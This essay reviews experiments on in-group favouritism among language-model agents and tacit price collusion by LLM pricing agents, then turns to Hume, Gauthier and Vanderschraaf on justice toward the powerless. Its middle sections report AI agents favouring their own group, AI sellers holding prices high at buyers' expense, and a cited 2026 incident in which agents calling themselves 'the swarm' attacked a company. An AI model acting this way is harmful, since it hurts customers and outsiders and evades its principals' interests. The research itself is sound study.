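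Walter Laurito and colleagues reported in *AI–AI Bias* (2025) that language models favour communications written by language models. This preference might come from familiar phrasing rather than any sense of belonging to a group, but either way it harms people whose own wording is passed over.

### Favouritism at a price

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) argues that experiments with free points exaggerate the effect of group labels. Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models in about 4,400 small societies, most of which had eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one peer from its own group and one from another, and logs recorded what the agents gave and received. Chen then gave each agent single decisions that differed in one respect at a time, such as whether the agent could see the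 group labels or the log.

In the free version, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the agent had to give away all the points. In the costly version, it could keep as many as it liked. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the insider minus those given to the outsider. The table shows the results for six of the models.

| Model | Label alone, free points | Label alone, agent may keep points | Added by ten rounds of history, agent may keep points |
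|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 2.72 | 1.53 | 0.73 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| gpt-6-astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

When agents could keep points for themselves, the label effect fell by about 2 to 7 points in all 12 OpenAI models where it had been above 3. Chen thinks that a model that can't keep points is more likely to treat the choice as an invitation to act out its group membership. Changing the task's wording produced results that support this. In a test with no history, agents that couldn't keep points gave everything to one side more than half the time. They did so only a quarter of the time after Chen deleted the phrase "you receive nothing either way", and never did so when they could keep points.

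Favouritism among agents without a history fell partly because they gave less to everybody, though, including outsiders. In the costly version, they kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, and an agent that keeps 7 can't favour anyone by more than 3.

Past conduct mattered much more than the label when points were costly. Ten rounds of history added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The agents also extended this favouritism to others with the same label whom they had never played with.

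Chen wrote histories for the agents to read, to find out what in the history produced this result. When everyone in the history split points equally, favouritism stayed between 0 and 1.6. When the agents' own group had been generous to the other side, the agents favoured the other side too, on all 15 OpenAI models. Chen concludes that the agents conform to whatever they have seen their group do.

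In another of these histories, groups generally favoured their own, but the insider the agent could give to had been stingy to it and the outsider had been generous. Eleven of the stronger models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest gave more to the stingy insider. When Chen showed the labels, some mid-sized models shifted back towards favouring their own group. People in Shasta kept a mental tally for each neighbour, and the stronger models seem able to do something similar with a log.

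Models that showed no favouritism in the ordinary games could still learn it. OpenAI's gpt-6-astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions, but it favoured insiders by 5.6 points after reading a history in which each group favoured its own members. Claude Opus 5.5 favoured insiders by only 0.83 points after that history, though it gave outsiders 3.23 points more than insiders when its own group had been generous to outsiders.

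The sizes of these effects depend on how the prompt is worded. Rewriting it in plain prose reduced the history effect on gpt-4.1-mini from 3.77 to about zero, and only nine of the stronger models showed a sizeable effect under every wording. Most figures are based on only four to eight societies per condition.

Newcomers did badly with the stronger models. On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, agents dividing 10 points between an established member and one that had just joined the group gave about 9 to the established member and about 1 to the newcomer. Chen says that such a newcomer starts "with no record, not with hostility". That may be the cause, but hostility would hardly have left the newcomer worse off. Ranchette owners in Shasta were in much the same position.

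### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the agents had to give up. Wang and colleagues found that gpt-4o-mini showed strong favouritism based on labels alone when it gave up nothing by allocating points. In Chen's societies, the same model's label effect fell by nearly half when it could keep points. The bias in the boarding school would probably also shrink if pupils had to give something up to act on it, though neither experiment combined such a sacrifice with human counterparts. The older result is less general still because the newest models, gpt-6-astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, showed no label effect even when they had nothing to give up.

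Even in the version where agents had to give up points, they lost nothing they could spend, whereas a bystander in Papua New Guinea who spent 2 kina gave up a fifth of a good day's wage. The agents did change their behaviour when they could keep points, so the instructions had some effect. But how an agent behaves with points may be a poor guide to what it would do with its owner's money or its own computing time.

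The experiments also measured different things. The boarding-school agents allocated points, and they treated humans evenly. The 12 models that Soffer and colleagues tested gave opinions, and they adopted an AI majority's wrong answer more often than a human majority's. These findings are compatible, since an agent can allocate points fairly between two groups and still trust one group's answers more. Humans did not benefit from being copied in that experiment, because the majority's answer was always wrong, but they stood to lose influence.

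Labels had their largest effects when agents had little other information and no reason to think hard. The colours in *LLMs Trust Their Own* had no history attached, and their effect mostly faded when models reasoned before answering. In Chen's societies, the label mattered less when giving meant a loss for the giver, and individual records could outweigh it. Agents probably use labels in place of missing information, but this is a guess based on separate experiments with different models and tasks.

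### A bias and a norm

Ellickson's norms depend on people who enforce them. When a model picks column 3 or copies an answer from Group Blue, no other agent would have punished it for choosing differently, so its favouritism is a bias rather than a norm of the kind he describes. The bystanders in Papua New Guinea came closer to enforcing a norm, although they probably learned whom to protect from life in their villages rather than from the game.

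Chen also wrote episodes into the agents' histories, including one in which a member of the agent's group cheated in a tournament. Agents gave the cheater almost nothing, and on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models nearly all of them spent a point to disavow the cheater publicly. When the rest of the group excused the cheating, the share who did so fell to 44 per cent on gpt-4.1, 42 per cent on gpt-4o and 8 per cent on o3. Several models were also more lenient with a cheater from their own group than with an outsider who cheated, much as the villagers were.

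In another episode, two members of an agent's own group robbed and blamed it for five rounds while the others went along. On 14 of the 15 models, between 92 and 100 per cent of the victims gave up 3 of their 10 points to leave when there was a third team to join. For agents that stayed, on 14 models, a public reprimand by the rest of the group restored their attachment to it better than an apology or the return of the points. Ellickson would recognize the importance of third parties here, though a weaker member of a human group can seldom leave so easily.

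These results show that agents respond to enforcement and sometimes pay to take part in it, but not that a group of agents would establish and maintain a norm. Chen wrote the offences and the group's reactions, and each agent responded separately, so no penalty changed an offender's behaviour.

An incident outside the laboratory may come closer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soffer and colleagues cite an investigation which reported that the agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and were under strong pressure to conform to norms that had emerged among them. A single incident reconstructed afterwards can't show whether those norms raised the agents' welfare, but the attack did harm a company outside their group.

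The important test for exclusion is whether group members penalize one of their own for treating an outsider fairly, as white people in the segregated South did. None of the experiments on AI agents tested this over repeated rounds in which agents could impose real penalties on each other. Villagers acting as bystanders could punish a clansman for giving money to the other clan, but on the whole they paid more to punish him the further his gift fell short of an equal share.

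## Pricing agents whose cooperation costs their customers

When a shop lowers its prices, its customers gain and the shop across the road loses business. The second shop can respond by lowering its own prices, and if both owners expect this, neither may want to cut prices first. Economists call the result *tacit collusion*, meaning that sellers cooperate to keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so, and their customers pay more.

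Some firms now let language models set prices. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted pricing tools built on generative AI. Researchers have run pricing agents against each other for hundreds of rounds, which gives each agent many chances to punish the others.

### A worked example

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them 2 a unit. At a price of *p*, customers buy 100 − 10*p* units a week. If competition pushes the price down to 2, customers buy 80 units. They would have paid between 2 and almost 10 for each unit, so their surplus (what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay) is half of 8 × 80, or 320. The shops make no profit.

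The shops' joint profit is highest at a price of 6, where they sell 40 units and make 4 on each, or 160 altogether. Buyers' surplus falls by 240, to half of 4 × 40, or 80. The shops get 160 of what buyers lose, and the other 80 is lost to everyone because 40 units that buyers value above their cost go unsold.

If the group consists of the two shops, its total welfare rises from 0 to 160, and the buyers' loss is an external cost that Ellickson's measure leaves out. If the buyers together paid the shops 200 a week to charge 2, each side would be 40 better off than at a price of 6. But with many buyers, each would prefer that the others pay.

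When both shops charge 6, each makes 80 a week, but a shop that drops to 5.99 takes every customer and makes almost 160 that week. Suppose the other shop then charges 2 from the next week on, leaving neither with any profit. If a shop values next week's money at a fraction *d* of this week's, keeping the price at 6 is worth 80 + 80*d* + 80*d*² and so on, or 80/(1 − *d*). This is at least 160, more than the shop makes by undercutting, whenever *d* is a half or more. With *n* shops, the minimum *d* is 1 − 1/*n*, or 0.8 for five shops.

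Most businesses value next week's money at far more than half of this week's, so two shops should manage this easily. Settling on a price is harder. The same threat can hold the price at 5 or 3. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory doesn't predict which outcome sellers will reach, so experiments are useful here.

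### What GPT-4 did

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents built on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. GPT-4 was the only one of five models that reliably found the most profitable price when it had no competitor. Each agent received both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profit, but not the demand formula. It could write notes to itself for the next round but could not send messages to its rival.

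Each product cost 1 to make. The two products differed a little, so a seller could charge slightly more than its rival and keep some customers. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its own price for a single round, was therefore 1.47 instead of 1. A monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92.

Every agent had instructions to maximize long-run profit and to explore different strategies. One version of the instructions, P1, added that the agent should not do anything that undermines profitability. The other, P2, encouraged risky or aggressive tests and mentioned that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. The researchers ran each version 21 times. Agents with P2 charged about 1.69 on average over the last 50 rounds, roughly halfway between the two benchmarks. Agents with P1 charged considerably more, sometimes above the monopoly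 price, and earned close to monopoly profits. P1 agents also said, when asked, that lower prices sell more, so the difference did not arise because P2 taught the agents something new. A merchant could pick either version without thinking about collusion.

Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars. Nearly all of those were about avoiding one, and about 60 per cent came from P1. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the games to an early round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by about 4 cents on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. The researchers also wiped the agent's other notes, but they did this in both cases, so it can't explain the opposite effects.

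There was less evidence of punishment. The researchers estimate that under P1, if a rival cut its price by 10 cents and kept it there, the other agent lowered its price by about 1 cent in the next round and about 2 cents eventually. That response is too small to deter a price cut. If both sellers charge 1.90 and one drops to 1.80, the demand formula implies that its profit rises by about 12 per cent, and is still about 9 per cent higher after the other seller lowers its price by 2 cents. These estimates come mostly from small, ordinary price changes, and a bigger cut might have provoked a harsher response. Still, actual retaliation probably did little to keep prices high, and Fish and colleagues attribute only part of the effect to the fear of price wars.

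### Newer models, more sellers and mixed markets

GPT-4 is now an old model, and in February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. Prices were still well above the competitive level, with an average of 1.79 and a median of 1.72, but profits were further from the monopoly level than GPT-4's.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated both versions with DeepSeek-V3.1. P1 again produced higher prices than P2, but the broader claim that either wording leads to high prices did not hold. While 76 per cent of P1 runs ended above the competitive price, only 29 per cent of P2 runs did, and P2 runs ended below it on average.

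Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used agents built on DeepSeek-R1 to test how well high prices survive when sellers differ. When two agents were both instructed to care about long-run profit, their prices ended 22 per cent above the competitive level. The gap fell to 10 per cent when one agent cared only about the short run, and to 7 per cent when one had less access to its competitor's past prices. It was almost unchanged, at 21 per cent, when a larger version of the model was paired with a smaller one. When the rival was a Q-learning program, an older kind of software that learns by trial and error, prices ended only 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level.

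Three patient sellers reached 36 per cent, four reached 11 per cent and five reached 3 per cent. The theory predicts the drop beyond three sellers but not the rise from two to three. That rise may be partly arithmetic, because the percentage is measured from the competitive price, which a third seller usually lowers.

The best test of mixed markets is *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee 2026), which put four sellers in a version of the same market. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. The sellers ran on the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning at its lowest setting. Each combination of models played 20 games of 200 rounds. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds for eight of the 11 combinations. In the two right-hand columns, profit runs from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level,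 and the buyers' measure runs from 0 at the monopoly level to 1 at the competitive level.

| Four sellers | Average price | Sellers' profit (0 = competitive, 1 = monopoly) | Buyers' surplus (0 = monopoly, 1 = competitive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| All Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
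| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

Four Claude sellers kept prices more than 40 per cent above the competitive level, so a market with four sellers is not necessarily competitive. Keppo and colleagues found 11 per cent, and the difference is probably due to the models, though the two experiments also gave agents different instructions and information.

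Mixing models did not reliably help buyers. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and settled at a higher price than the other models, so markets with two Gemini sellers tended to end with high prices. Buyers did best when all four models were present, and this is the firmest result. Lee warns that most of the differences between mixed and unmixed markets are too uncertain to rely on individually.

Low profits don't always mean that sellers are competing. In most of the GPT sellers' games, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying, which hurt both the sellers and the customers.

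How a firm sets up its agent can affect prices as much as its choice of model. Bichler and colleagues studied sellers of identical goods, as in the worked example, where competition should bring the price close to cost. Agents that set a price every round after reading the full history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high. Agents that set a range of prices every 25 rounds or so, using a summary of their own profits, moved towards the competitive price when they played each other. Calling the model less often saves sellers money, so buyers may benefit if sellers choose this second set-up to cut costs. But when the researchers mixed different set-ups, one agent sometimes held a high price while the other sold just below it, and both prices stayed above cost.

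These are all laboratory markets with a fixed demand formula. The field evidence concerns older software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations that found margins rose in local two-station markets after both stations adopted pricing algorithms, but not when only one did. This fits the finding that a patient agent can't keep prices up alone.

### Is a high price a norm?

The sellers have much in common with Ellickson's neighbours. They meet repeatedly, can see each other's prices, and can hurt each other. But they lack a cheap way to penalize one offender. A Shasta rancher could gossip about a careless neighbour and lose almost nothing. A seller who punishes an undercutter by cutting its own price loses money, and so do any other sellers who had kept their prices up.

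A market with four sellers, unlike one with two, has third parties who could punish a seller for undercutting another, but the agents in Lee's markets seldom punished anyone. After round 30, Gemini sellers lowered their price in only 22 per cent of the cases where a rival had just undercut them, and Claude sellers in 18 per cent. DeepSeek sellers could therefore charge about 6 cents less than Gemini sellers and take much of the profit for themselves. Gemini sellers did the most to raise the price but earned less from it than Claude or DeepSeek sellers. A person in Shasta who carried that much of the burden would eventually complain.

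High prices in these markets look more like a habit than a norm, since a norm needs penalties for breaking it. GPT-4 agents come a little closer to having a norm, because they occasionally expressed a fear of retaliation in their notes. Sellers who can communicate come closer still. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), where several sellers and buyers traded at once, sellers built on language models colluded more when they could message each other.

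The habit does not reliably maximize the sellers' welfare either. In four of the 20 all-Gemini games, every seller stayed at the opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. In the double auctions, too, sellers often earned less overall when they colluded more. A defender of Ellickson can fairly answer that a few hundred rounds between programs are a poor test of a theory about people who have lived side by side for years. But anyone who wants to apply his hypothesis to pricing agents has to explain why the agents sometimes settle on a price that is bad for everyone.

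### Why buyers are outside, and what protects them

Customers are outsiders here even though they deal with the sellers every week. They can respond to high prices only by not buying. In the worked example, that possibility leads the shops to charge 6 instead of 9, but 6 is the price that suits the shops best once they have allowed for lost sales. A single customer who stays away gives up a purchase she wanted and costs the shop 4. In the experiments, a formula stands in for the buyers and the agents' instructions mention only profit, so buyers depend mostly on outside help.

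American law generally forbids price-fixing only when the sellers have agreed to it, so two shops that each keep their price at 6 for fear of a price war have probably done nothing illegal. Courts are now deciding when sellers' use of the same pricing software counts as an agreement.

Two cases concern hotels that used software from Cendyn. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim against Las Vegas hotels. According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels To Proceed*, the plaintiffs had not alleged that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data, and the court held that using the same software was not enough by itself to support the claim.

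On 29 July 2026, in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, another appeals court let a similar claim against Atlantic City hotels go ahead. The hotels had allegedly supplied private data on prices and occupancy, and accepted the software's recommended rates about 90 per cent of the time, while rates rose and occupancy fell. Some lawyers see a split between the courts, but Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* attributes the different outcomes to the facts alleged, which seems right because the private data was so important to the decision. The court made no finding about how the software works.

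The Department of Justice has also focused on private data. In 2024 it sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, and the next year it added several large property managers as defendants. Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* describes a proposed 2026 judgment that would bar Willow Bridge, one of those managers, from using tools that draw on competitors' private information. New Jersey passed two laws the same summer, on algorithmic rents and on pricing based on personal data.

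None of this would clearly apply to the agents in the experiments, which had no private data about their rivals and no common adviser. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His remark concerned whether firms understand their own software, and it does not remove the need for an agreement. A regulator would also have difficulty assigning blame, because in Lee's mixed markets the seller that raised the price usually gained less than the sellers that followed it.

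Garra tried three ways of bringing prices down, with seven runs for each version of the instructions. The figures below are for P1, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Without any intervention, the agents reached 0.57. A warning in their instructions that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 0.24. A penalty that grew with the size and duration of the overcharge reduced it to 0.08, though the agents did not know about the penalty and saw only lower profits.

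Lee reports that in *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of sellers who choose quantities instead of prices, outside penalties also reduced collusion but an instruction not to collude did not. However, Garra could calculate the penalty from a known competitive price. A real regulator would have to estimate that price from costs and demand, which the sellers know better, and would sometimes fine an honest firm.

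**New sellers.** Garra's third method was to add a seller that picked its prices at random around the old competitive price. Every run then ended below the new competitive benchmark. This method had the largest effect of the three but was the least realistic, because the new seller wasn't trying to make a profit. A real seller might see that everyone else was charging 6 and do the same. High profits attract competitors, and Keppo and colleagues found that prices came down with four or five sellers. But the four Claude sellers stayed near the monopoly level.

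A buyers' agent that shopped for thousands of households could give them some of the power they lack individually. In the worked example, it could offer all its business for a year to whichever shop first agreed to charge 4. That shop would make 120 a week instead of 80, and the other couldn't punish it until the contract ended. The buyers' surplus would rise from 80 to 180.

This works only if the shopping agent is hard to manipulate. *Institutional AI* cites research by Affonso (2026) in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of shopping agents built on language models. Consumers were worse off, even though the platforms and sellers had made no agreement.

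## Hume's argument: what is owed to those who cannot retaliate

In 1751 the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, imagined creatures with less power than shoppers, who can at least stop buying. These creatures live among us and can reason, but they are so much weaker than us in body and mind that they can't resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we treat them. Hume thought that "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They could own nothing that we had to leave alone, and would have to "instantly resign" whatever we wanted.

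Hume uses "justice" to mean the rules that let people keep what they have, trade it by consent and rely on promises. Ellickson takes much the same basic rights as settled, so he leaves out Hume's question of who gets those rights and why.

### The argument in steps

Hume arrives at the creatures by changing the conditions of human life one at a time and asking whether justice would survive. If nature supplied everything in unlimited amounts, nobody would bother with property, just as nobody owns the air. If everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, boundary stones between fields would be pointless, and Hume notes that affectionate families come close to this. After a shipwreck, survivors may grab whatever will save them. A decent man who falls among ruffians may take any sword he can reach, whoever owns it. In each case the rules of property no longer do any good, and Hume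 concludes that they no longer bind anyone. His reasoning about the creatures goes roughly like this:

1. The rules of justice get all their moral force from being useful to society.
2. Where keeping them would be useless, nobody has a duty to keep them.
3. Restraint is useful only if taking whatever we like would cause some inconvenience.
4. The creatures can't resist or retaliate, so taking their things causes no inconvenience.
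5. Restraint towards them is therefore useless, and we have no duty of justice to them.
6. Compassion is a separate source of duty, and it still forbids cruelty.

The trouble is in steps 3 and 4. Hume says that justice serves *public* utility, and a rule against robbing the creatures would be very useful to them. It lacks public utility only if they aren't part of the public. Hume supplies that premise by saying that our dealings with them "could not be called society", because society requires some degree of equality. So he excludes the creatures because they are weak, and then concludes that society loses nothing when we rob them. Someone who thinks the public includes everybody who can gain or lose could accept steps 1 and 2 and still reject the conclusion.

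Hume thought that animals were plainly in the creatures' position, but he was less comfortable about people. Europeans in the Americas, he wrote, were tempted to imagine themselves that far above the native peoples, and so threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, finds it hard to tell how Hume would have defended the charge of injustice, because Hume says no more about the case. The word "imagine" suggests he might have said that the Europeans overestimated their superiority. But then the charge would fail wherever their advantage really was overwhelming, so this can't be the right reason for condemning what they did.

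His other human example is women, whom men in many nations had reduced to something like slavery. The men were strong enough to maintain this if they stayed united, but Hume thought that women could usually break the alliance with their charms and gain a share of the men's rights. The passage is condescending, but it contains the serious point that people who can't defeat the strong may still be safe if the strong are not united.

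Sugden thinks modern readers underrate the duties that Hume leaves in place. In the earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, which Sugden considers the deeper book, a father's duty to look after his children comes from humanity, not justice, and seems just as strict as the duty to repay a debt. Hume also says there that a rich man has a moral obligation to share what he doesn't need with people in want. In Sugden's view, duties of justice and humanity arise from different feelings but are equally binding. That is a fair account of the *Treatise*, but in the *Enquiry* the two also require different things. Humanity requires us to be gentle with the creatures, but because we owe them no duties of justice, we may take their houses.

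### When the threat of retaliation is enough

The calculation for the two shops also applies to Hume's problem. Suppose two people deal with each other repeatedly. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate, someone who exploits a cooperating partner gets 5, and both get 1 once cooperation has collapsed. A victim of exploitation never cooperates again. As before, *d* is the value of the next round as a fraction of this one.

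Steady cooperation is then worth 3/(1 − *d*). Exploiting the partner brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The fraction is the gain from cheating once divided by the drop in the cheater's payoff when the victim stops cooperating.

If the victim can't retaliate, exploiting her yields 5 every round, and the total, 5/(1 − *d*), is greater than the 3/(1 − *d*) from cooperating, whatever *d* is. Even an exploiter who values future rounds has no reason to stop, because they only give him more chances to exploit her. This is why Ellickson's definition of a close-knit group requires reciprocal power as well as repeated dealings.

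There are also cases in between. If the victim's retaliation can push the exploiter's payoff down only to 2, cooperation needs a *d* of two-thirds. At 2.5 it needs 0.8, and at 3 or above no realistic *d* is enough. A person therefore loses her protection once her worst retaliation leaves the exploiter no worse off than if he had treated her decently, which can happen long before she is as helpless as Hume's creatures.

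### Gauthier's exclusion

The philosopher David Gauthier drew the general conclusion in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to derive morality from rational self-interest, as the constraints that people would accept because each does better when everybody accepts them. In a passage that Sugden quotes, Gauthier acknowledges that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". The philosopher Peter Vallentyne reads him as also leaving out children and future generations, because able adults can get whatever these groups offer without their agreement.

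Someone can be left outside the agreement for lacking the power to hurt us, like Hume's creatures, or for lacking the power to help us, like most of the people Gauthier excludes. But being useful doesn't protect someone who can't withhold what she makes. If one of Hume's creatures grew excellent wheat, anyone who wanted it could still take it.

The view has some intuitive support. Eriksson (2024), in *Rättvisa som ömsesidig nytta* ("Justice as Mutual Benefit"), imagines that a group has grown tomatoes together and someone who didn't help asks for some. It would be kind to share them, but it doesn't seem unjust for the growers to keep them all. The example is much less persuasive if the person asking will starve without the tomatoes and was never able to garden.

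Gauthier wrote that readers who found his conclusions shocking should trust theory over intuition, and ask what weight their moral intuitions could have if morality belongs within rational choice. But his answer depends on that premise, which those readers doubt.

### Rights that don't depend on power

Critics of Gauthier raise what philosophers call the Vulnerability Objection. They argue that a theory under which people are owed nothing because they are weak may describe prudent bargaining, but it isn't a theory of justice.

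In a 1990 article, Allen Buchanan contrasted theories that base a person's rights on what she can contribute with "subject-centred" theories, which base them on facts about the person herself, such as her needs. Under the first kind, Hume's creatures would gain a right to their own houses if they found a powerful weapon, even though their needs and their ability to reason had not changed. They would have had that right all along under a subject-centred theory.

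Martha Nussbaum made the case at length in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), which deals with disabled people, foreigners and animals. She thinks people have claims because of their dignity, and that they live together out of sociability as well as for gain. She also objects to letting able adults choose principles for one another and only afterwards asking what everyone else should get.

She is partly criticizing John Rawls, who agreed that bargaining power shouldn't decide what is just. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes him as denying that "threat advantage" is a basis of political justice. But Rawls also set aside people whose permanent disabilities are too severe for them to cooperate in the usual way, and he said that no account of justice should be expected to cover every case. He rejected the idea that the strong may take whatever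 they can get, but he didn't say what they owe to people who can't contribute at all.

Buchanan and Nussbaum are more convincing than Gauthier about what people deserve, but their theories have a different gap. A right based on need or dignity gives nobody a selfish reason to respect it, so the theories leave open who would protect Hume's creatures in practice.

### Protection by other people

Suppose a man deals in every round with one person who can't retaliate and four neighbours who can, with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 in each relationship as before. If only victims retaliate, he will exploit the weak person for ever. Now suppose all four neighbours stop cooperating with anyone who exploits her.

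A man who is about to lose everybody's goodwill has no reason to spare anyone, so he does best to cheat all five people at once, gaining 2 from each, or 10 in total. In every later round he gets 2 more from the weak person than he would by treating her well, but 2 less from each of the four neighbours, which leaves him 6 worse off. He does no better by cheating if 10 ≤ 6*d*/(1 − *d*), so *d* must be at least 0.625. With two neighbours, *d* must be at least 0.75 to protect her, and a single neighbour can't protect her at all. With twenty neighbours, the minimum falls to 0.525, almost as low as for two people who can defend themselves.

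So the weak can be nearly as safe as the strong if enough people take their side. But a neighbour who shuns the exploiter gives up a relationship worth 3 a round for one worth 1, and the weak person can't repay him. The villagers in Papua New Guinea paid to punish on behalf of strangers, though much less than for their own clan. The four neighbours could just as well shun anyone who treated the weak person *kindly*, because, as with the shops' prices, the same kind of threat can support very different rules among patient people. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem.

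Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, uses enforcement by others to answer the Vulnerability Objection. He argues that the critics have assumed a "Contribution Requirement", under which only people who add to the benefits of cooperation may share them. Theories of mutual advantage must exclude people who could contribute but refuse, or everyone would be tempted to shirk. But someone who can't contribute isn't refusing, so a society could give her a share without tempting anyone else to stop working.

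He supports this with the Provider-Recipient game, which he develops further in his book *Strategic Justice*. Each round pairs people at random, and one of them, the provider, divides a good. An active partner can reject the offer, which destroys the whole good, but an inactive one, who might be ill, has to accept it. Everyone is inactive some of the time. The rule is to offer half to an innocent partner and nothing to a guilty one. People become guilty by offering an innocent partner less than half, and active partners then reject any offer they make, however generous. Providers therefore share with people who can't retaliate, because others will punish them if they don't.

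Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, accepts that healthy people gain from this rule because it insures them against their own bad spells. Even a provider who meets only inactive partners gains if he is inactive himself more than about 29 per cent of the time. But she objects that healthy people would gain still more from a rule of sharing with everyone except the permanently inactive.

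In an invented village, ten farmers have a neighbour who can never work. Over eleven weeks, each of the eleven needs help for one week, and everyone else who can work gives that person a morning's labour. Each morning's labour is a loss of 1 to the giver and a gain of 2 to the recipient. A farmer gains 18 in the week he needs help and loses 10 over the other weeks, for a net gain of 8. If the farmers leave the neighbour out, each loses only 9, for a net gain of 9. With no scheme, each gains 0. Including her is much better for the farmers than having no scheme, which is Vanderschraaf's point, but slightly worse for them than leaving her out, which is Eriksson's.

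Eriksson considers several ways of closing this gap, but none helps everyone. If the farmers couldn't tell who would recover, they would have to help everyone or no one, but they usually can tell. A society can build ramps so that more people can work, but selfish people will pay for ramps only if the extra work is worth more to them than the ramps cost. Parents will insist on including a disabled child, but she may outlive them. Eriksson concludes that Vanderschraaf brings in an outside moral assumption when he drops the Contribution Requirement. Vanderschraaf makes the same complaint about Gauthier, whose bargainers start out with property rights.

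On this point Eriksson has the better argument. But Vanderschraaf claims only that self-interested people *can* agree to share equally, not that they will. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, finds this enough to refute critics who think that such a society could never protect the vulnerable. He concedes that nothing guarantees this protection, and says defenders must argue that a guarantee is too much to demand. He leaves open how *likely* the protection is and wants researchers to study it. Vanderschraaf worries instead that the theory could be too inclusive, since without a Contribution Requirement justice might have to cover embryos and some animals.

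Sugden agrees with Eriksson that helping people who can never help back isn't mutually advantageous, but he doesn't think this matters. His evidence is a practice in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, in which workers took up a collection for anyone who was off sick. A worker who didn't contribute lost his good standing, and with it his claim to help. Sugden thinks that people who already follow the rule "everyone who is not sick should contribute" would find it easy to add "if they can", and might find it inhumane to leave somebody out because of a disability. For Sugden, it is enough that once everyone expects the wider rule, keeping it is in each person's interest, provided that not too many people need help without being able to give it.

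Critics might want the weak person to have a claim of her own. Van Schoelandt points out in a footnote that a society might protect vulnerable people because it owes this to its stronger members. The weak person would then be safe as long as her neighbours cared, but if they all stopped caring at once, robbing her would wrong nobody. Sugden is right that she receives the same protection either way while the rule lasts, but with a claim of her own she could still object when it ends.

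### Whether the hypothesis inherits the problem

Ellickson is predicting norms, not recommending them, so Buchanan and Nussbaum don't directly contradict him. A prediction can be accurate even if the outcome it predicts is unfair. Sugden defends Hume in a similar way, reading the *Treatise* as psychology. On this reading, Hume wanted to explain why people feel bound by certain rules, but his critics assume he was trying to say which rules deserve to be called just.

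But the hypothesis faces the factual version of the problem, which is that the weak cannot make a group count them. In the village, including the eleventh neighbour gives the ten farmers 80 and her 20, or 100 altogether. Excluding her gives the farmers 90 and her nothing. Ellickson's standard is the total, so if she is a member it supports including her, even though every farmer is a little worse off. Gauthier's standard would not, because it requires each person to gain. Nothing in Ellickson's account gives the farmers an incentive to choose the 100, however, because she has no favours to withhold. She therefore raises the same dilemma for him as the ranchette owners, who did have votes. Either the village isn't close-knit, or she isn't a member and the hypothesis predicts that the farmers will settle on the 90.

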